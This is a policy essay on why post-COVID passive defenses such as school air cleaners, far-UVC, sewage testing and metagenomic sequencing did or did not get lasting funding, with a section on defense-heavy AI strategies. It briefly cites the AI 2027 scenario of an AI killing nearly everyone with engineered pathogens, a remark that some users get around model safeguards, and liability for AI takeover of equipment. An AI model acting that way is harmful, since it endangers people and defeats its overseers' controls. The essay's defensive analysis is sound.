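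The same sequence can call for different responses depending on where it turns up. Anthrax in the sewage of Uvalde, Texas, is expected because the bacterium lives in the soil there. The Johns Hopkins researchers would investigate Japanese encephalitis virus in Miami, but would suspect a laboratory error if Nipah virus appeared in Nashville. County health officers have no standard guide to these distinctions. During the 2024 bird flu outbreak in dairy cattle, several sites reported sudden detections of the virus, and health departments spent scarce staff time looking for human cases. The virus had come from milk processing plants and the washing of farm vehicles.

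More sequencing could make this problem worse. An engineered outbreak may happen once in many decades, or never, so even one false alarm a year would make almost every alarm false, and officials could learn to ignore them. The Johns Hopkins researchers see a precedent in BioWatch, a federal program that has tested the air of American cities for biological weapons since 2003. State and local officials lost trust in it because of its false positives, and they also lacked agreed procedures for responding.

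SecureBio has partly addressed the problem by having AI models review flagged reads first. The models query genetic databases, follow a written rubric and settle the clear-cut cases, which has cut human reviewers' work by about 80%. This should mean fewer harmless findings reach officials, but it does not determine who can order more tests or warn hospitals on a holiday weekend, or what evidence they need first.

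The Johns Hopkins researchers recommend ranking signals by level of concern, with a set of actions for each level and a named person to call. They also want health departments to rehearse with the laboratories before the first real detection. Their model is PulseNet, a CDC network that compares the DNA of bacteria from patients to find outbreaks of food poisoning. It introduced sequencing gradually, with common methods and trained staff in every state, and the CDC estimates that it prevents 270,000 illnesses a year. PulseNet's task is easier because its staff look for known bacteria and usually respond by tracing and recalling a food. But a system for detecting unknown pathogens could still adopt its training and shared standards at little cost.

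Data do not always reach the right people either. Adalja and colleagues found that some airport programs do not routinely send their results to the nearest city, and that federal agencies run parallel systems that share little. They consider this a problem of governance, not technology. A White House order could fix much of it without waiting for more money from Congress.

### Privacy and distrust

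Untargeted sequencing reads human DNA along with everything else in a sample, and it could reveal how common HIV or other sensitive conditions are in a neighborhood. Adalja and colleagues warn that this could stigmatize communities and that officials might later use the data for other purposes. The risk is smaller at a treatment plant that serves a million people than at a hospital or a military base, where samples come from a small, known group.

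Laboratories can remove human sequences before sharing data, and Grimm wants the health department to set rules for doing so. Adalja and colleagues call for explicit federal policies on data retention and oversight. These measures would address most of the risk from publication but do less to prevent misuse by the organization that holds the original samples, so legal limits matter as much as filtering software.

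Some people on the political right object to the surveillance itself. *The New American* argues that Biothreat Radar would tie Americans into a global network shaped by the World Health Organization and the World Economic Forum, and that testing at airports could normalize health checks at borders and prepare the way for vaccine passports. It also objects to the Defense Department's role. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who shares some of this audience, had presented Biothreat Radar in *The Wall Street Journal* as the first item in a plan to restore trust in the CDC.

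Sampling requires nothing of most people, but it is reasonable to worry that governments might use the results to justify measures that do, such as travel restrictions. It would help if the law specified in advance what officials may do in response to a sequencing result. Fears of mandatory tests or vaccines for entry have less support, because the traveler program relies on volunteers and the budget request contains no such requirement.

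So far this distrust has not stopped Republicans from backing the program, perhaps because the administration presents it as a way to keep foreign diseases out of the country. Distrust may have a greater effect at the airport, where travelers who distrust the CDC can decline the swab. If enough of them do, the program will detect new pathogens later. Sampling airplane waste and city sewage avoids this problem because it doesn't require individual consent.

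## Why some defenses were paid for and others were not

Open opposition explains little of what happened to the six efforts. Few people campaigned against cleaner classrooms or sewage testing, though Belgian businesses disliked their air law and some conservatives distrust Biothreat Radar. The table shows each effort's progress on the five steps of uptake as of December 2026. Sewage testing in Europe has two rows because England stopped a working program while the EU created a legal duty to test.

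| Defense | Standard or plan | Money committed | Installed | Still running years later | Results used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air in schools | Partly: local plans, no binding target | Yes: about $9 billion in US districts' third-round plans | Yes, in an unknown number of rooms | Partly: Boston yes, Munich has no count | Partly: Boston looks for faults |
| Ventilation standards and laws | Yes | No | No known effect | No | No |
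| Far-UVC lamps | Partly: exposure limits | Research money only | A few sites | Unknown | No |
| US sewage network | Yes | Yes, mostly emergency money | Yes: about 1,300 sites | Yes: six years | Yes: polio, measles |
| England's sewage testing | Yes | Yes, then withdrawn | Yes: 74% of the population | No: stopped in 2022, smaller restart | Yes: surge testing |
| Sewage testing under EU law | Yes | Left to each country | No reliable count | Too early | Too early |
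| Metagenomic sequencing | Yes | Partly: mostly donors in the US | About 30 US sites | Partly: since 2023 | Little sign so far |

In every row, the people protected cannot see the protection working, and the program appears to have had no line of its own in a regular national budget. Because all the cases share these features, they cannot explain why the cases turned out differently. Three older defenses provide some contrast: drinking-water treatment, fire codes, and BioWatch (the federal air monitors for biological weapons).

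### Do voters reward prevention?

The usual explanation for neglected prevention is that voters do not reward what they cannot see. The best-known evidence comes from Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), which tested whether the president's party gained votes in US counties where the federal government spent more on disaster relief, such as payments for ruined crops, or on preparedness, such as flood control. The study followed each county through the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and controlled for national swings, storm damage and the party's previous result.

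Healy and Malhotra measured spending as the logarithm of dollars per person plus one. The coefficient on relief was 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party

0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) ≈ 0.77 percentage points.

In Healy and Malhotra's estimates of how disaster spending affects votes, the coefficient on preparedness was −0.136, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even the top of its 95% confidence interval is only about 15% of the estimate for relief. Federal spending fit this pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004. Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. The statistical uncertainty around that figure runs from about $3 to $27, but even $3 would justify spending more.

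Some of Healy and Malhotra's other results suggest that invisibility is not the full explanation. Voters rewarded relief only when it was paid directly to individuals. Collective relief, such as clearing debris, earned no votes, although residents could hardly miss it. Large preparedness projects earned no more votes than small ones. Voters may simply have been grateful for a check, which neither clean air nor sewage testing provides. Healy and Malhotra had no data on news coverage, so they could not test whether voters had heard of the projects.

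Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenge the conclusion that voters care only about relief. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023, and explained to them the difference between prevention and relief spending. In 2021, 69% wanted the government to prioritize prevention and 20% preferred relief. Respondents also rated an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention improved the governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

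People may be more generous toward hypothetical governors than real ones, so the researchers also looked at ballots. Voters approved 82% of the 11 disaster preparedness referendums that state legislatures put to them, compared with 75% of legislature-referred referendums on all subjects. That gap amounts to less than one referendum, but the results show no sign that voters dislike paying for prevention. The survey used an online panel instead of a random sample, although the large majority for prevention held among Republicans and people who distrust government.

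The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely learn who paid for it. A survey tells every respondent what the governor did, but few voters could name the official responsible for a levee. Gasper and Reeves (2011) found that from 1970 to 2006 voters responded far more to what presidents and governors did about severe weather than to the damage, so voters do respond when they can see an official acting. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, based on a national survey experiment, reports that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, and that state legislators were open to spending more on preparedness.

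Invisible defenses therefore probably struggle to get funding mainly because politicians get little credit for them. That fits the US sewage network, which has sponsors in both parties but no budget line. But invisibility does not explain the differences in the table. A filter is no easier to notice in a school than in a café, yet many schools bought filters. Residents are even less likely to notice a sampler at a sewage plant than a lamp on a ceiling, but samplers were deployed much more widely.

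### Budgets after the emergency

Congress tends to fund preparedness in bursts. The CDC's Public Health Emergency Preparedness grants, a main source of federal support for state and local readiness, received more than $900 million a year soon after the attacks of September 2001. By fiscal year 2020 they had fallen to $675 million. In 2023, after three years of COVID-19, they received $735 million. Prices had risen by about 17% since 2020, so the grants were worth roughly 7% less than before the pandemic.

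Emergency money hid this for a while. *Public Health Infrastructure in Crisis* (McKillop, Lieberman and Farberman, 2025) reports that in 2025 the US health department abruptly ended more than $12 billion of COVID-era grants to state and local health departments. The grants had also paid for better laboratories and data systems, which departments would need in any outbreak. Courts halted the terminations for the governments that sued. The administration's 2026 budget then proposed cutting emergency preparedness funding by 52%. *White House budget would imperil already-strained public health system* (McGill, 2026) reports that Congress rejected that budget, but the 2027 request again included a cut of $356 million for the federal preparedness agency.

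Health agencies in the same government estimated in July 2026 that preparing for pandemics and other health emergencies would take $53.5 billion over three years, while flat funding would provide $20 billion, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare*. The estimate covers mainly vaccines and drugs. Agencies have an interest in high estimates, but a gap that large is hard to explain by self-interest alone.

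Fading attention could explain why England halted its program in 2022, why Munich failed to count its air cleaners and why Belgium had repeated delays. It explains other cases poorly. The EU adopted its sewage directive in 2024, the CDC expanded measles testing in 2025, and most of the growth in American metagenomic sequencing came after the emergency ended. These efforts had purposes beyond COVID-19, whereas the English government treated its program as part of the pandemic response.

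Public concern fell, though by less than some figures suggest. Healy and Malhotra note that 30% of New Orleans residents in late 2006 named flood defenses among their top two priorities for rebuilding, while only 2% ranked them as the top concern in mid-2008. The questions differed, and the second counted only first choices. In the surveys by Gilens and colleagues, support for spending more on prevention fell by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale between 2021 and 2023, but respondents still strongly preferred prevention to relief.

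Timing mattered more for clean air. Congress approved all three rounds of school relief by March 2021, but ASHRAE did not publish Standard 241 until June 2023. By then the deadline for committing the first round had passed, the deadline for the second was three months away, and most districts had chosen their projects. Far-UVC lamps were still expensive, and their makers had no trial results to show. If a standard and a proven product had been ready in 2020, a great deal of relief money would have been available for them.

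### Weak evidence, and the example of clean water

Perhaps buyers who held back were right to. That is a good explanation of why they held back on far-UVC, which still lacks a published randomized trial, and a reasonable defense of governments that declined to rebuild old ventilation systems for health reasons alone.

However, public funding did not closely match the evidence. More US school districts spent relief money on cleaning and disinfection than on ventilation, although the evidence that COVID-19 spread on surfaces was weak. Sewage testing had given useful warnings and had an estimated return many times its cost, yet the US network was close to running out of money in 2026. If weak evidence were the main obstacle to funding, the network should have been among the easiest of the six defenses to fund.

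Cities adopted drinking-water treatment without the kind of proof that critics of far-UVC want. Jersey City began chlorinating its whole supply in 1908, after suing its water company over water quality. Other American cities followed within a few years, and treatment eventually became routine for public water systems.

Researchers still dispute how much clean water reduced deaths. In *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances* (2005), David Cutler and Grant Miller credited it with nearly half of the fall in death rates in major American cities in the early twentieth century, and with three-quarters of the fall in infant deaths. But in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2022), Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees studied 25 cities between 1900 and 1940 and found that neither filtering nor chlorinating water contributed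 substantially to the decline in total or infant deaths.

City officials at the time could not have known either result. But they could track typhoid, which spreads through water contaminated by sewage and which doctors recorded as a cause of death. It accounted for only about 2% of American deaths in 1900, which makes the lower estimates plausible, but a mayor could point to the number each year. Clean air has no equivalent measure, because a child may catch influenza at school, at home or on the bus, and most cases are never recorded. Sewage testing comes closest when it looks for polio or measles, which are rare enough in rich countries for each case to matter. American officials have also acted most clearly on the results for those diseases.

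### Who pays, and how fire codes changed it

Private building owners bear the cost of cleaner air, while most of the benefit goes to other people. This fits the cases of far-UVC, Standard 241 and Belgium's law, where legislators worried about the cost to small cafés. It also partly fits schools. U.S. districts readily bought equipment when Congress was paying, but Munich's contract covered only three years of maintenance, after which the city or its schools would have to pay.

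The mismatch explains much less about sewage testing. A national government spends taxpayers' money to protect the same taxpayers, so it has no obvious reason to underfund the testing. England's government was in that position, yet it closed its program. Individual US states have a weaker incentive because their warnings also help their neighbors. Few appear to have replaced CDC grants with their own money.

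Sewage testing also requires few people to agree to it, an advantage that is easy to confuse with better incentives. The average site in the US network covers roughly 110,000 people, while an air cleaner in the example classroom covers 25, and somebody has to buy, place and maintain each cleaner. Water treatment works on the same scale as sewage testing, with one plant protecting a city. The utility adds the cost to every customer's bill, so nobody can drink the water without paying for its treatment.

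Fire protection, like clean air, has to be installed one building at a time, and a developer who pays for a safer staircase will probably have sold the building before any fire. Three things made developers pay. Disasters gave legislators a reason to act, as in New York after the Triangle factory fire killed 146 workers in 1911. Insurers had money at stake, and in 1905 their national association published a model building code for cities to adopt. Local inspectors could refuse to let a building open, so a builder's competitors had to bear the same cost.

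The same system has failed where builders saw a cost and few owners asked for the protection. Since 2009 the main US model code for houses has called for sprinklers in new one- and two-family homes, but home builders fought the rule, and only two states, California and Maryland, require them statewide. So a written code does not guarantee adoption even in fire safety, the field that supporters of indoor air standards would most like to copy. Standard 241 also lacks the insurance incentive that fire protection has. A fire destroys insured property, but an infection caught in a restaurant rarely leads to a claim against the owner, so the owner has no premium to save by preventing it.

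### Legal duties and budget lines

A legal requirement is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a defense going. Without one, Scotland and Wales kept testing sewage and Boston keeps changing its air filters, while Belgium has postponed the requirements in its air law. It is too early to tell whether the EU's sewage directive will keep testing going.

Drinking water rules in the United States suggest that a legal duty helps get testing done. Federal standards require public water systems to test their water and report the results, but they do not cover private wells, whose owners have to arrange and pay for their own tests. The rule works on utilities partly because they already had staff, revenue and treatment plants, whereas Belgium asked thousands of small businesses to start from nothing on indoor air.

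A budget line offers a different kind of protection because it can keep a program funded when Congress does not pass a new budget. Congress often misses its October deadline and passes a temporary extension, as the experts McGill interviewed expected it to do in 2026. Such an extension usually carries forward the previous year's amounts, so a program with its own line keeps its funding, but one that has relied on leftover emergency money has no amount to carry forward. The US sewage network had to find new money each time its old money ran low, whereas a program with a line can continue until someone removes it.

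None of the six efforts can test this, since none appears to have had such a line. BioWatch can.

### BioWatch: poor reviews and two decades of money

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started BioWatch in 2003, in response to the anthrax letters of 2001. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) describes about 600 collectors in more than 30 areas, most of them outdoors. Each draws air through a filter for up to 24 hours. Staff then take the filter to a laboratory, which tests it by PCR for a short list of agents. The result arrives 12 to 36 hours after the collector captures an agent. DHS deployed the system quickly, without enough testing of what it could detect.

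BioWatch received poor reviews for years afterwards. By 2012 it had cost about $1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times (2012). WUSF (2015) reported that it produced 149 false positives between 2003 and 2014, or about one a month. Some came from harmless natural relatives of the target bacteria. GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) concluded that the Department of Homeland Security had no reliable information about whether the system could detect an attack. Officials said that it could detect one large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but they had never set the performance requirements needed to check this.

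None of this ended BioWatch. Its budget was $87 million in 2014, or about $145,000 for each collector, about 50% more than the CDC has been spending on each of its sewage sites. DHS canceled an automated version of BioWatch in 2014 and another upgrade in 2018, then began work on a replacement. Government scientists told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that the replacement might be even less useful than the original, and DHS later paused it, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*. Because these efforts failed, officials kept the old system running while they waited for something better.

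BioWatch has continued even though Congress reorganized the department's work on weapons of mass destruction in its 2026 spending act and the office that ran the program no longer exists (Coyle (2026), *DHS CWMD Office to Close*). In April 2026 the department offered about 20 BioWatch grants worth $10 million in total, mostly for large metropolitan areas (HigherGov's *Homeland Security BioWatch Program* (2026)). The 2027 budget request would keep funding the program, according to AFCEA, an association for military and security technology.

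BioWatch is strong evidence against two of the explanations. Its benefit is at least as invisible as that of sewage testing, since it has never had an attack to detect, and the evidence that it works is weaker. It could have survived for other reasons, such as having its own entry in the department's budget and being small enough to escape notice. At $87 million, it would take about 0.14% of the department's $64.2 billion for 2026, according to the total in House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Homeland Security*. Supporters of sewage testing are asking for nearly ten times that share of the CDC's core budget.

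Local officials also had reasons to defend BioWatch. An opinion article in The Hill, by a writer who had worked with the program's parent office, reports that Seattle's health and public safety leaders met regularly only through the city's BioWatch committees. Such benefits can be real even if the detectors are poor. Fear of blame probably mattered too. An official who closed BioWatch would get little credit for the savings and much blame if an attack followed. Few people would blame a health official for an outbreak that a closed sewage monitoring site might have caught a week earlier.

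### Does security money go further?

Healy and Malhotra cite airport security after September 2001 as prevention that governments do spend heavily on. They attribute this to its visibility, since every passenger walks through it. BioWatch suggests that fear of an enemy may be enough to get a defense funded even when it isn't visible.

Among the six efforts, the security label has helped programs win support but has brought in modest sums. England's new sewage program received £4.3 million from a national security fund, a small fraction of what the old health program probably cost in a year. The Trump administration has presented Biothreat Radar as protection against foreign and engineered threats, but Congress provided little of the extra money requested for 2026. In September 2026, DHS said it planned "large investments" in biosurveillance (FedScoop, *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance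 as it ramps up capabilities*, 2026), but planning is only the first step of uptake.

Congress provided the largest sum in the table to help schools reopen and recover, not for security, and some districts chose to spend part of it on improving indoor air. The strongest legal requirement came from an environmental law. A passive defense can therefore be adopted as part of several larger causes, and security is one of them.

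### What six cases can support

The explanations that hold up apply to different defenses. The main obstacle to clean air in private buildings is that owners pay for improvements that benefit other people's health, and weak evidence gives them a defensible reason to wait. For sewage testing, the lack of a regular budget line matters more, because it left a cheap and useful program dependent on emergency money. Fading attention helps explain when funding began and ended. Invisible benefits make every program harder to defend, but water treatment, fire codes and BioWatch all kept their support though most people never noticed them.

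The cases also suggest an explanation not on the original list. Passive defenses did best when they were a small part of something that people already wanted or had to do. Schools paid for filters with relief money, England rebuilt its sewage testing on a polio network, and the EU put surveillance into a law on water pollution. People pay for water treatment through their water bills and for fire protection as part of the cost of a permit. Standard 241, the Belgian act and the two American sewage bills had to win support on their own, and none has yet secured money or binding duties. This explanation was proposed only after the results were known, so it needs testing on other cases.

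Six cases are too few to tell six explanations apart, especially when several apply to the same program. The cases are also not independent. American schools and the US sewage network drew on money from the same relief act, and metagenomic laboratories depend on sewage plants that already take part in testing. All six cases were prominent enough to leave a record, so proposals that ministries dropped in 2021 are missing, which probably makes uptake look better than it was.

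The older comparisons are skewed toward successes. Water treatment and fire codes are famous because they succeeded, but upper-room ultraviolet, which mostly disappeared, is an equally fair comparison. Nearly all the evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe, where trust in government, building ownership and memories of earlier epidemics differ from those in East Asia. A study of Japan, South Korea or Taiwan could show whether the funding split between sewage testing and clean air holds elsewhere.

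## What defense-heavy AI strategies ask of the public

Several plans for living with powerful AI also include cleaner air and sewage testing. Their proponents expect AI systems that can help design a pathogen or attack a power grid to spread eventually, and they want societies to become harder to harm before that happens. Most also support some limits on AI. Every plan depends on somebody buying, installing and maintaining the defenses, in most cases before any AI-related disaster has made voters want them.

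### Four plans and who would pay for them

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. Measures can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. Against an AI-designed virus, for example, a DNA supplier could refuse a suspicious order, filters could clean the air, and hospitals could treat the sick. They see adaptation as a complement to controls on developers, which they expect to become less practical as the number of developers grows. They address their recommendations to governments, industry and outside organizations, which spreads the cost across many payers.

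Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely more heavily on defense in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that governments should concentrate on resilience, because keeping capable AI in a few hands is hard to enforce and leaves society fragile if the effort fails. Many protections would be outside the AI model, such as email filters that block phishing messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. They also expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, because organizations change slowly. This is less reassuring about misuse than about jobs, since a criminal can use a new model without waiting for organizations to change, while defenses in places like hospitals depend on those organizations.

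Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his defense-based strategy "d/acc", for decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines a dangerous new virus in 2042. Most people do nothing at first, because filters and ventilation in most buildings already protect them. About 60% put on a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay home if they test positive, and the outbreak is over in two months.

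Buterin considers public goods funding essential, since open projects that nobody controls often lack a business model. One method he has worked on, quadratic funding, gives a project more matching money when many people donate to it. He acknowledges that this often becomes a popularity contest, where visible projects win money and those in the background get none. Filters and sewage samplers would probably lose out on funding for the same reason. Quadratic funding also suits developing an open-source filter better than maintaining it in a thousand cafés.

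OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) states the division of labor most plainly. The company offers approved laboratories and health agencies access to its biology models and promises to share evidence about what works. It invites governments to fund testing, modernize procurement, support manufacturing and turn successful pilots into lasting programs. Post-pandemic efforts mostly ran into trouble at these later steps.

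OpenAI mentions clean air in one sentence of the plan, alongside better respirators and infection control, as something AI may help develop and deploy. Early warning gets a full chapter. OpenAI writes that its tools should strengthen existing surveillance institutions, not displace them, which assumes that governments will keep funding those institutions. The CDC's sewage monitoring network nearly ran out of money three months after OpenAI published the plan.

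### How much cleaner the air would have to be

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. In one of its endings, the AI kills nearly everyone with engineered pathogens in 2030. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the scenario keeps defenses roughly where they are while AI advances rapidly. He estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, fast personal testing threefold, and treatments that strengthen the immune system 1.5-fold. Together these would cut spread 18-fold, within his overall range of 10 to 20, which he thinks would stop even measles.

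The estimated tenfold reduction leaves little room for error. It would not stop measles in a population without immunity, where each case typically infects 12 to 18 other people. Air cleaning is the only fully passive measure, and on its own it would stop only diseases in which each patient infects fewer than four others. The threefold gain from testing depends on infected people staying home, which many could not afford to do for long during COVID-19.

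Intercept, a $500 million philanthropic fund launched in June 2026 to reduce respiratory infections, has set more modest targets. *Ending respiratory infections* (Ransohoff, Petty and Sok, 2026) describes its two goals. One is air cleaning that removes more than 75% of infectious particles and reaches more than half of the indoor spaces that matter for transmission. The other is a shot, spray or pill that prevents more than 75% of symptomatic infections across many respiratory viruses and that about 60% of people would take.

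Suppose that the cleaned spaces account for half of all transmission, that risk is proportional to the virus in the air, and that the drug reduces transmission as much as it reduces symptoms. For a virus whose patients would each infect three people,

new infections per patient = 3 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.75) × (1 − 0.6 × 0.75) ≈ 1.03.

The most contagious of the usual winter viruses would therefore be close to dying out, which supports Intercept's argument for combining the two. Clean air alone would reduce the figure from 3 to about 1.9. Buterin's fourfold cut would require a 75% reduction everywhere people infect each other, including their homes. Partial coverage would still slow an epidemic and give other measures more time.

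A 75% reduction is also demanding in a single room. The example classroom receives 358 cubic feet of outdoor air a minute if it meets ordinary American ventilation standards. Removing three-quarters of the remaining virus would take an additional 1,074 cubic feet of clean air a minute, three times the outdoor supply, which four portable cleaners could provide. At the prices used earlier, the cleaners would cost $2,800 over five years, or about $22 a year per occupant. At that rate, covering the 50 million pupils in US public schools would cost $1.1 billion a year. Intercept's whole fund would last less than six months, so it can pay for evidence and product development but not for deployment.

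### Owners, agencies and firms

The plans combine defenses that need very different numbers of people to say yes.

| Who has to adopt it | Examples | Effect of partial coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of building owners and households | Filters, far-UVC lamps, personal air testers | Protects people in the covered rooms |
| A few public agencies | Sewage testing, sequencing, respirator stockpiles | Can give warning for a whole region |
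| A few firms | Screening DNA orders, fixing software flaws | One unprotected supplier or program may be enough for an attacker |

The first two groups resemble the six post-pandemic efforts, and the second has the better record. One government surveillance program covered most of England's population. Cleaning the air for as many people would require hundreds of thousands of building owners to agree.

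Decisions can still be slow when only a few people make them. In *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing*, Grimm proposes that the CDC sequence 10% to 20% of the samples from its sewage and traveler programs. The parts of those programs that private partners run cost only $37 million a year, less than half a percent of the CDC's 2024 budget. Grimm blames the agency's structure for its failure to look beyond known threats. The CDC began with a broad mandate for disease surveillance but split into units for particular pathogens, so no unit is responsible for a test that covers all of them.

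COVID-19 provides little evidence about the third group. DNA suppliers can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences, and their customers would notice little more than a slightly higher price or a short delay. A government could require this of a few dozen companies far more easily than it could inspect every restaurant. But an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen, whereas a school's filters help its pupils even if the school next door has none.

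Software belongs only partly in this group. Buterin expects developers to use AI to find flaws before they release a program, which would protect users without any effort from them. Automatic updates already do this for many phones and browsers. But a small hospital or water utility may run old equipment that nobody can update without shutting it down. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, which describes the priorities of the OpenAI Foundation, the body that controls OpenAI, company co-founder Wojciech Zaremba writes that many large companies can spend heavily on their own security, while other important organizations with fewer resources will struggle to deploy AI-based defenses in time. Cybersecurity for those organizations has the same problem as clean air, because it depends on thousands of separate owners with small budgets.

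### Years of uptake and a window of months

Governments that rely on defense have to install it in the window before a dangerous AI capability spreads. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, called this window an "adaptation buffer" in a 2025 essay. She argued that governments should use it to prepare, because trying to stop the spread indefinitely is unrealistic and could require very intrusive controls. OpenAI similarly says it wants to build defensive applications before less responsible people can use similar capabilities for harm.

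Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are the clearest route to wide availability. By late 2026 the best of them were only months behind the leading closed models. Buterin guesses that whatever is possible on a supercomputer will be possible on a laptop five years later, but the lag between open and closed models matters more here, because an attacker can rent computers to run a model too big for a laptop.

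| Effort | Period | Progress | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's first sewage program | July 2020 to May 2021 | Two-thirds of the population | 10 months |
| England's new sewage program | August 2025 to September 2026 | Over 40% of the population | 13 months |
| US school relief money | March 2020 to June 2022 | 46% of districts had spent some on ventilation | 2 years |
| US sewage network | September 2020 to March 2024 | More than 1,400 sites | 3.5 years |
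| ASHRAE 241 | June 2023 to December 2026 | No binding adoption | 3.5 years so far |
| US metagenomic sequencing | 2021 blueprint to 2026 | About 30 sites | 5 years |
| EU sewage law | October 2022 to December 2030 | First data sets due | 8 years |
| Belgium's indoor air law | November 2022 to December 2037 | Duties due to cover all public places | 15 years |

Only the two English programs took about a year or less. In both, a central agency paid for sewage testing. The second program could build on a polio network, while the first had emergency money and a public that was living through the disease. A country that waited for a dangerous AI capability to appear would face the deadline without the first program's advantages, since people would probably not yet have been harmed.

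The comparison is too pessimistic in some respects. Estimates of the open-weight lag compare models on general tests, and a model that does well on those may still be poor at helping with biological weapons. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and OpenAI points out that progress in biology requires physical work. Governments can start before the window opens if developers warn them that a capability is approaching. But companies sell access to closed models long before open-weight models catch up, and some users get around the safeguards.

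Limits on AI could lengthen the window. Buterin would rely on legal liability first, but if he became convinced that stronger measures were necessary, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one to two years. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of work under complacency. That is an exaggeration, but urgency did speed up work. ASHRAE wrote a standard in six months that would normally take years, and England built a national sampling network in ten months. Without that urgency, two extra years would not have been enough for most of the efforts in the table.

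### Who is paying now

AI companies, their foundations and their staff have become significant funders of biological defense. The OpenAI Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants under its AI Resilience program when Zaremba described it. The program covers biology, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, and its grants include $17.2 million for SecureBio. Zaremba lists indoor air cleaning, protective equipment and medical treatments among the technologies to strengthen. The foundation also plans to put $25 billion into resilience and life sciences "in the years ahead", but gives no dates and doesn't say how it will divide the money.

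That would be a very large sum, but the grants so far are small compared with public programs. They total $130 million across all four areas, about what the CDC has been spending each year on its sewage monitoring network.

In October 2026 the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to develop medical countermeasures against new pathogens. The government will contribute £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have together pledged up to £200 million, according to The News International's *World’s first AI-powered lab aims to prevent future pandemics* (2026). The same package includes an extra £120 million for the government's AI Security Institute and £70 million for a center to protect infrastructure from cyberattacks. Ben Spencer, the opposition's AI spokesperson, called the package a "shopping list of projects" without a strategy.

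The laboratory's state funding alone is about 23 times the £4.3 million that England's new sewage program has received from the national security fund. Vaccines and drugs could save more lives than either clean air or sewage testing, so prioritizing them may be right. But people have to take them, and a country has to detect a new pathogen before it can develop a countermeasure.

Intercept is the largest of these efforts to include clean air. Its main funders are the payments company Stripe and its founders Patrick and John Collison, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, Flu Lab, a dozen people from the trading firm Jane Street, and Bill Gates. Individual Anthropic employees also gave, and Coefficient Giving is among the supporters. Ransohoff and her co-authors do not say how the $500 million will be split between drugs and air cleaning. Some of the money may also be included in the OpenAI Foundation's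 grants, so adding the totals could count it twice.

Intercept plans to pay for the kind of evidence that buyers of far-UVC lamps lack. It wants air-cleaning results equivalent to a phase 3 trial, the large final test of a drug before approval. It has also assembled potential customers to advise on products, including Anthropic, Meta, JP Morgan and two big office landlords, BXP and Kilroy, which could install equipment in many buildings at once. No purchases have been announced.

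Buterin's ideas have also attracted some commercial money. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that interviewed him, his essay on defensive technology inspired the startup incubator Entrepreneur First to launch a program for companies building it. Startups can sell lamps or security software to willing customers, but they have less to offer where no single buyer receives the benefit.

### Funders with a stake in AI

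Companies whose products might help someone cause a pandemic have a good reason to pay for protection against one. Fire insurers were in a similar position when they published a model building code in 1905. But insurers lost money in every fire, while an AI company would pay for the damage from an AI-assisted pandemic only if a court or legislature held it responsible.

Buterin would strengthen that incentive with liability. He would consider holding users, the companies that offer AI services and, in some cases, developers responsible for harm. He also suggests making equipment owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic damage, which would push them to secure it. Liability could work fairly well for computers, because investigators can often trace an attack to a particular machine, but it would do much less for clean air, because almost nobody can prove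 which room they caught a virus in.

The companies also benefit from the belief that society can defend itself, because legislators' confidence in filters, vaccines and early warning makes the case for restricting AI models look weaker. The defenses can still be good, and Intercept's work would be worthwhile even if AI had never been invented. But outsiders should be cautious about funders' estimates of how quickly defenses will arrive, especially in arguments about regulation.

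Donations can also stop, as they may for far-UVC now that Coefficient Giving no longer prioritizes it. The EU's charge on drug and cosmetics makers for sewage cleanup is closer to a lasting arrangement because a law sets who pays and how much. But a court could annul that charge, and nobody has yet imposed a comparable one on AI companies for biological defense.

### What could go better than after COVID-19

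Many people are worried about AI, which could increase support for defenses against AI-designed viruses. Fear of an attack probably helped BioWatch keep its funding for two decades. However, people who fear AI may want governments to slow it down more than they want air filters in their offices. Potential customers, health experts and suppliers told Intercept that the public and decision-makers do not treat indoor air as an urgent problem outside a pandemic.

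Cheaper technology is a firmer reason. Far-UVC lamps cost much less than they did in 2022, and AI now does most of SecureBio's first review of unusual genetic sequences. Buterin agrees that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly today, but he argues that an AI economy that could cover the land with factories by 2030 could also install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

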